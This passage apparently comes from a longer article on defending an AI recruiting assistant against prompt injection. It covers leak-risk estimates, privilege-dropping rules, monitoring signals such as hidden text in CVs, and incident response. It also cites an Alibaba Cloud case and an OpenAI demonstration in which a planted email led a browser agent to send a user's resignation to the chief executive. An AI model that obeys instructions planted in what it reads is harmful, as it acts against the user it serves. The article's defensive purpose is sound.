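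The result depends heavily on the 1% success rate for leaks, which is the hardest number to estimate. Removing the tool saves more than it costs only if the rate is above 0.18%, while restricting the tool does so at any rate above 0.05%. Measured rates for good models fall on both sides of these values, depending on the test, so the cheaper restriction is the safer choice when the developer is unsure.

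The number of attempts can also change. If a command that works spreads among job applicants, both the number of attempts and the success rate will rise, and estimates based on last year's figures will be far too low.

The $10,000 figure is also only an average, and the employer in this example actually pays either nothing or $500,000. Over five years, with ten attempts, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%. A large company might accept that risk, but a small one might not survive a leak. The candidates whose files leak also suffer, as does the person who loses an interview to a cheat. The employer should count those losses even if it never has to pay for them.

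David C cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under that rule, an assistant that has just read a CV shouldn't have unrestricted access to email.

An application whose worst outcome is a silly poem can go ahead with few restrictions. If the worst outcome is serious but software can block it, as with the leaked files, the developer should restrict the application. The decision is harder when the dangerous action is the application's purpose, as with an agent that pays strangers' invoices without supervision. If neither software nor a person can check the payments, and the company couldn't bear the loss, the company should not deploy the agent.

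### Noticing an attack and responding

An employer that accepts some risk needs to notice when an attack succeeds. David C advises developers to work out in advance what attackers might want and what normal use looks like. For the recruiter's assistant, these events would deserve attention:

- The model requests a tool or an address that scoring a CV doesn't require.
- The extracted text contains sentences that aren't visible on the page.
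- A CV's score drops sharply when the developer removes one suspicious passage and runs it again.
- CVs from unrelated candidates share the same unusual wording.

The logs should record the actions that software allowed as well as those it blocked. Fogel warns that lists of approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier, because the agent already had permission for everything the attacker needed.

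Fogel also wants monitoring that works as fast as the agents and automatic ways to stop them, since an attack can unfold in minutes. Because most alarms will be false, the automatic response should be easy to reverse, such as holding an email until the recruiter has checked it. He recommends short-lived credentials too, which limit how long a misled agent can use its access.

In the Alibaba Cloud case, the developer who noticed the strange errors investigated carefully. He sent nothing back, repeated the requests with a separate program that verified the server's identity, and then tried another client. The responses appeared only when a request carried the official tool's exact identifier, which suggested that they came from the service itself and not from a tampered copy of the tool. One other user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, and The Hacker News notes that the company's explanation,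 a high rate of requests, doesn't fully fit the evidence.

If the recruiter's assistant sends a false invitation, somebody must have the authority to switch off its email tool at once. The developer should then replace its credentials, save the original CV and the logs, and remove any summaries or notes the assistant made from the CV. The recruiter can review other decisions from the same period and contact anyone the attack affected.

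OpenAI uses the attacks its automated attacker finds to repair the safeguards around its browser agent and to train the model. In one demonstration, a planted email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. An employer that rents its model can't retrain it, but can report the attack to the provider and block the route it used in the employer's own software. The employer should repeat the attack on a test copy before turning the email tool back on.
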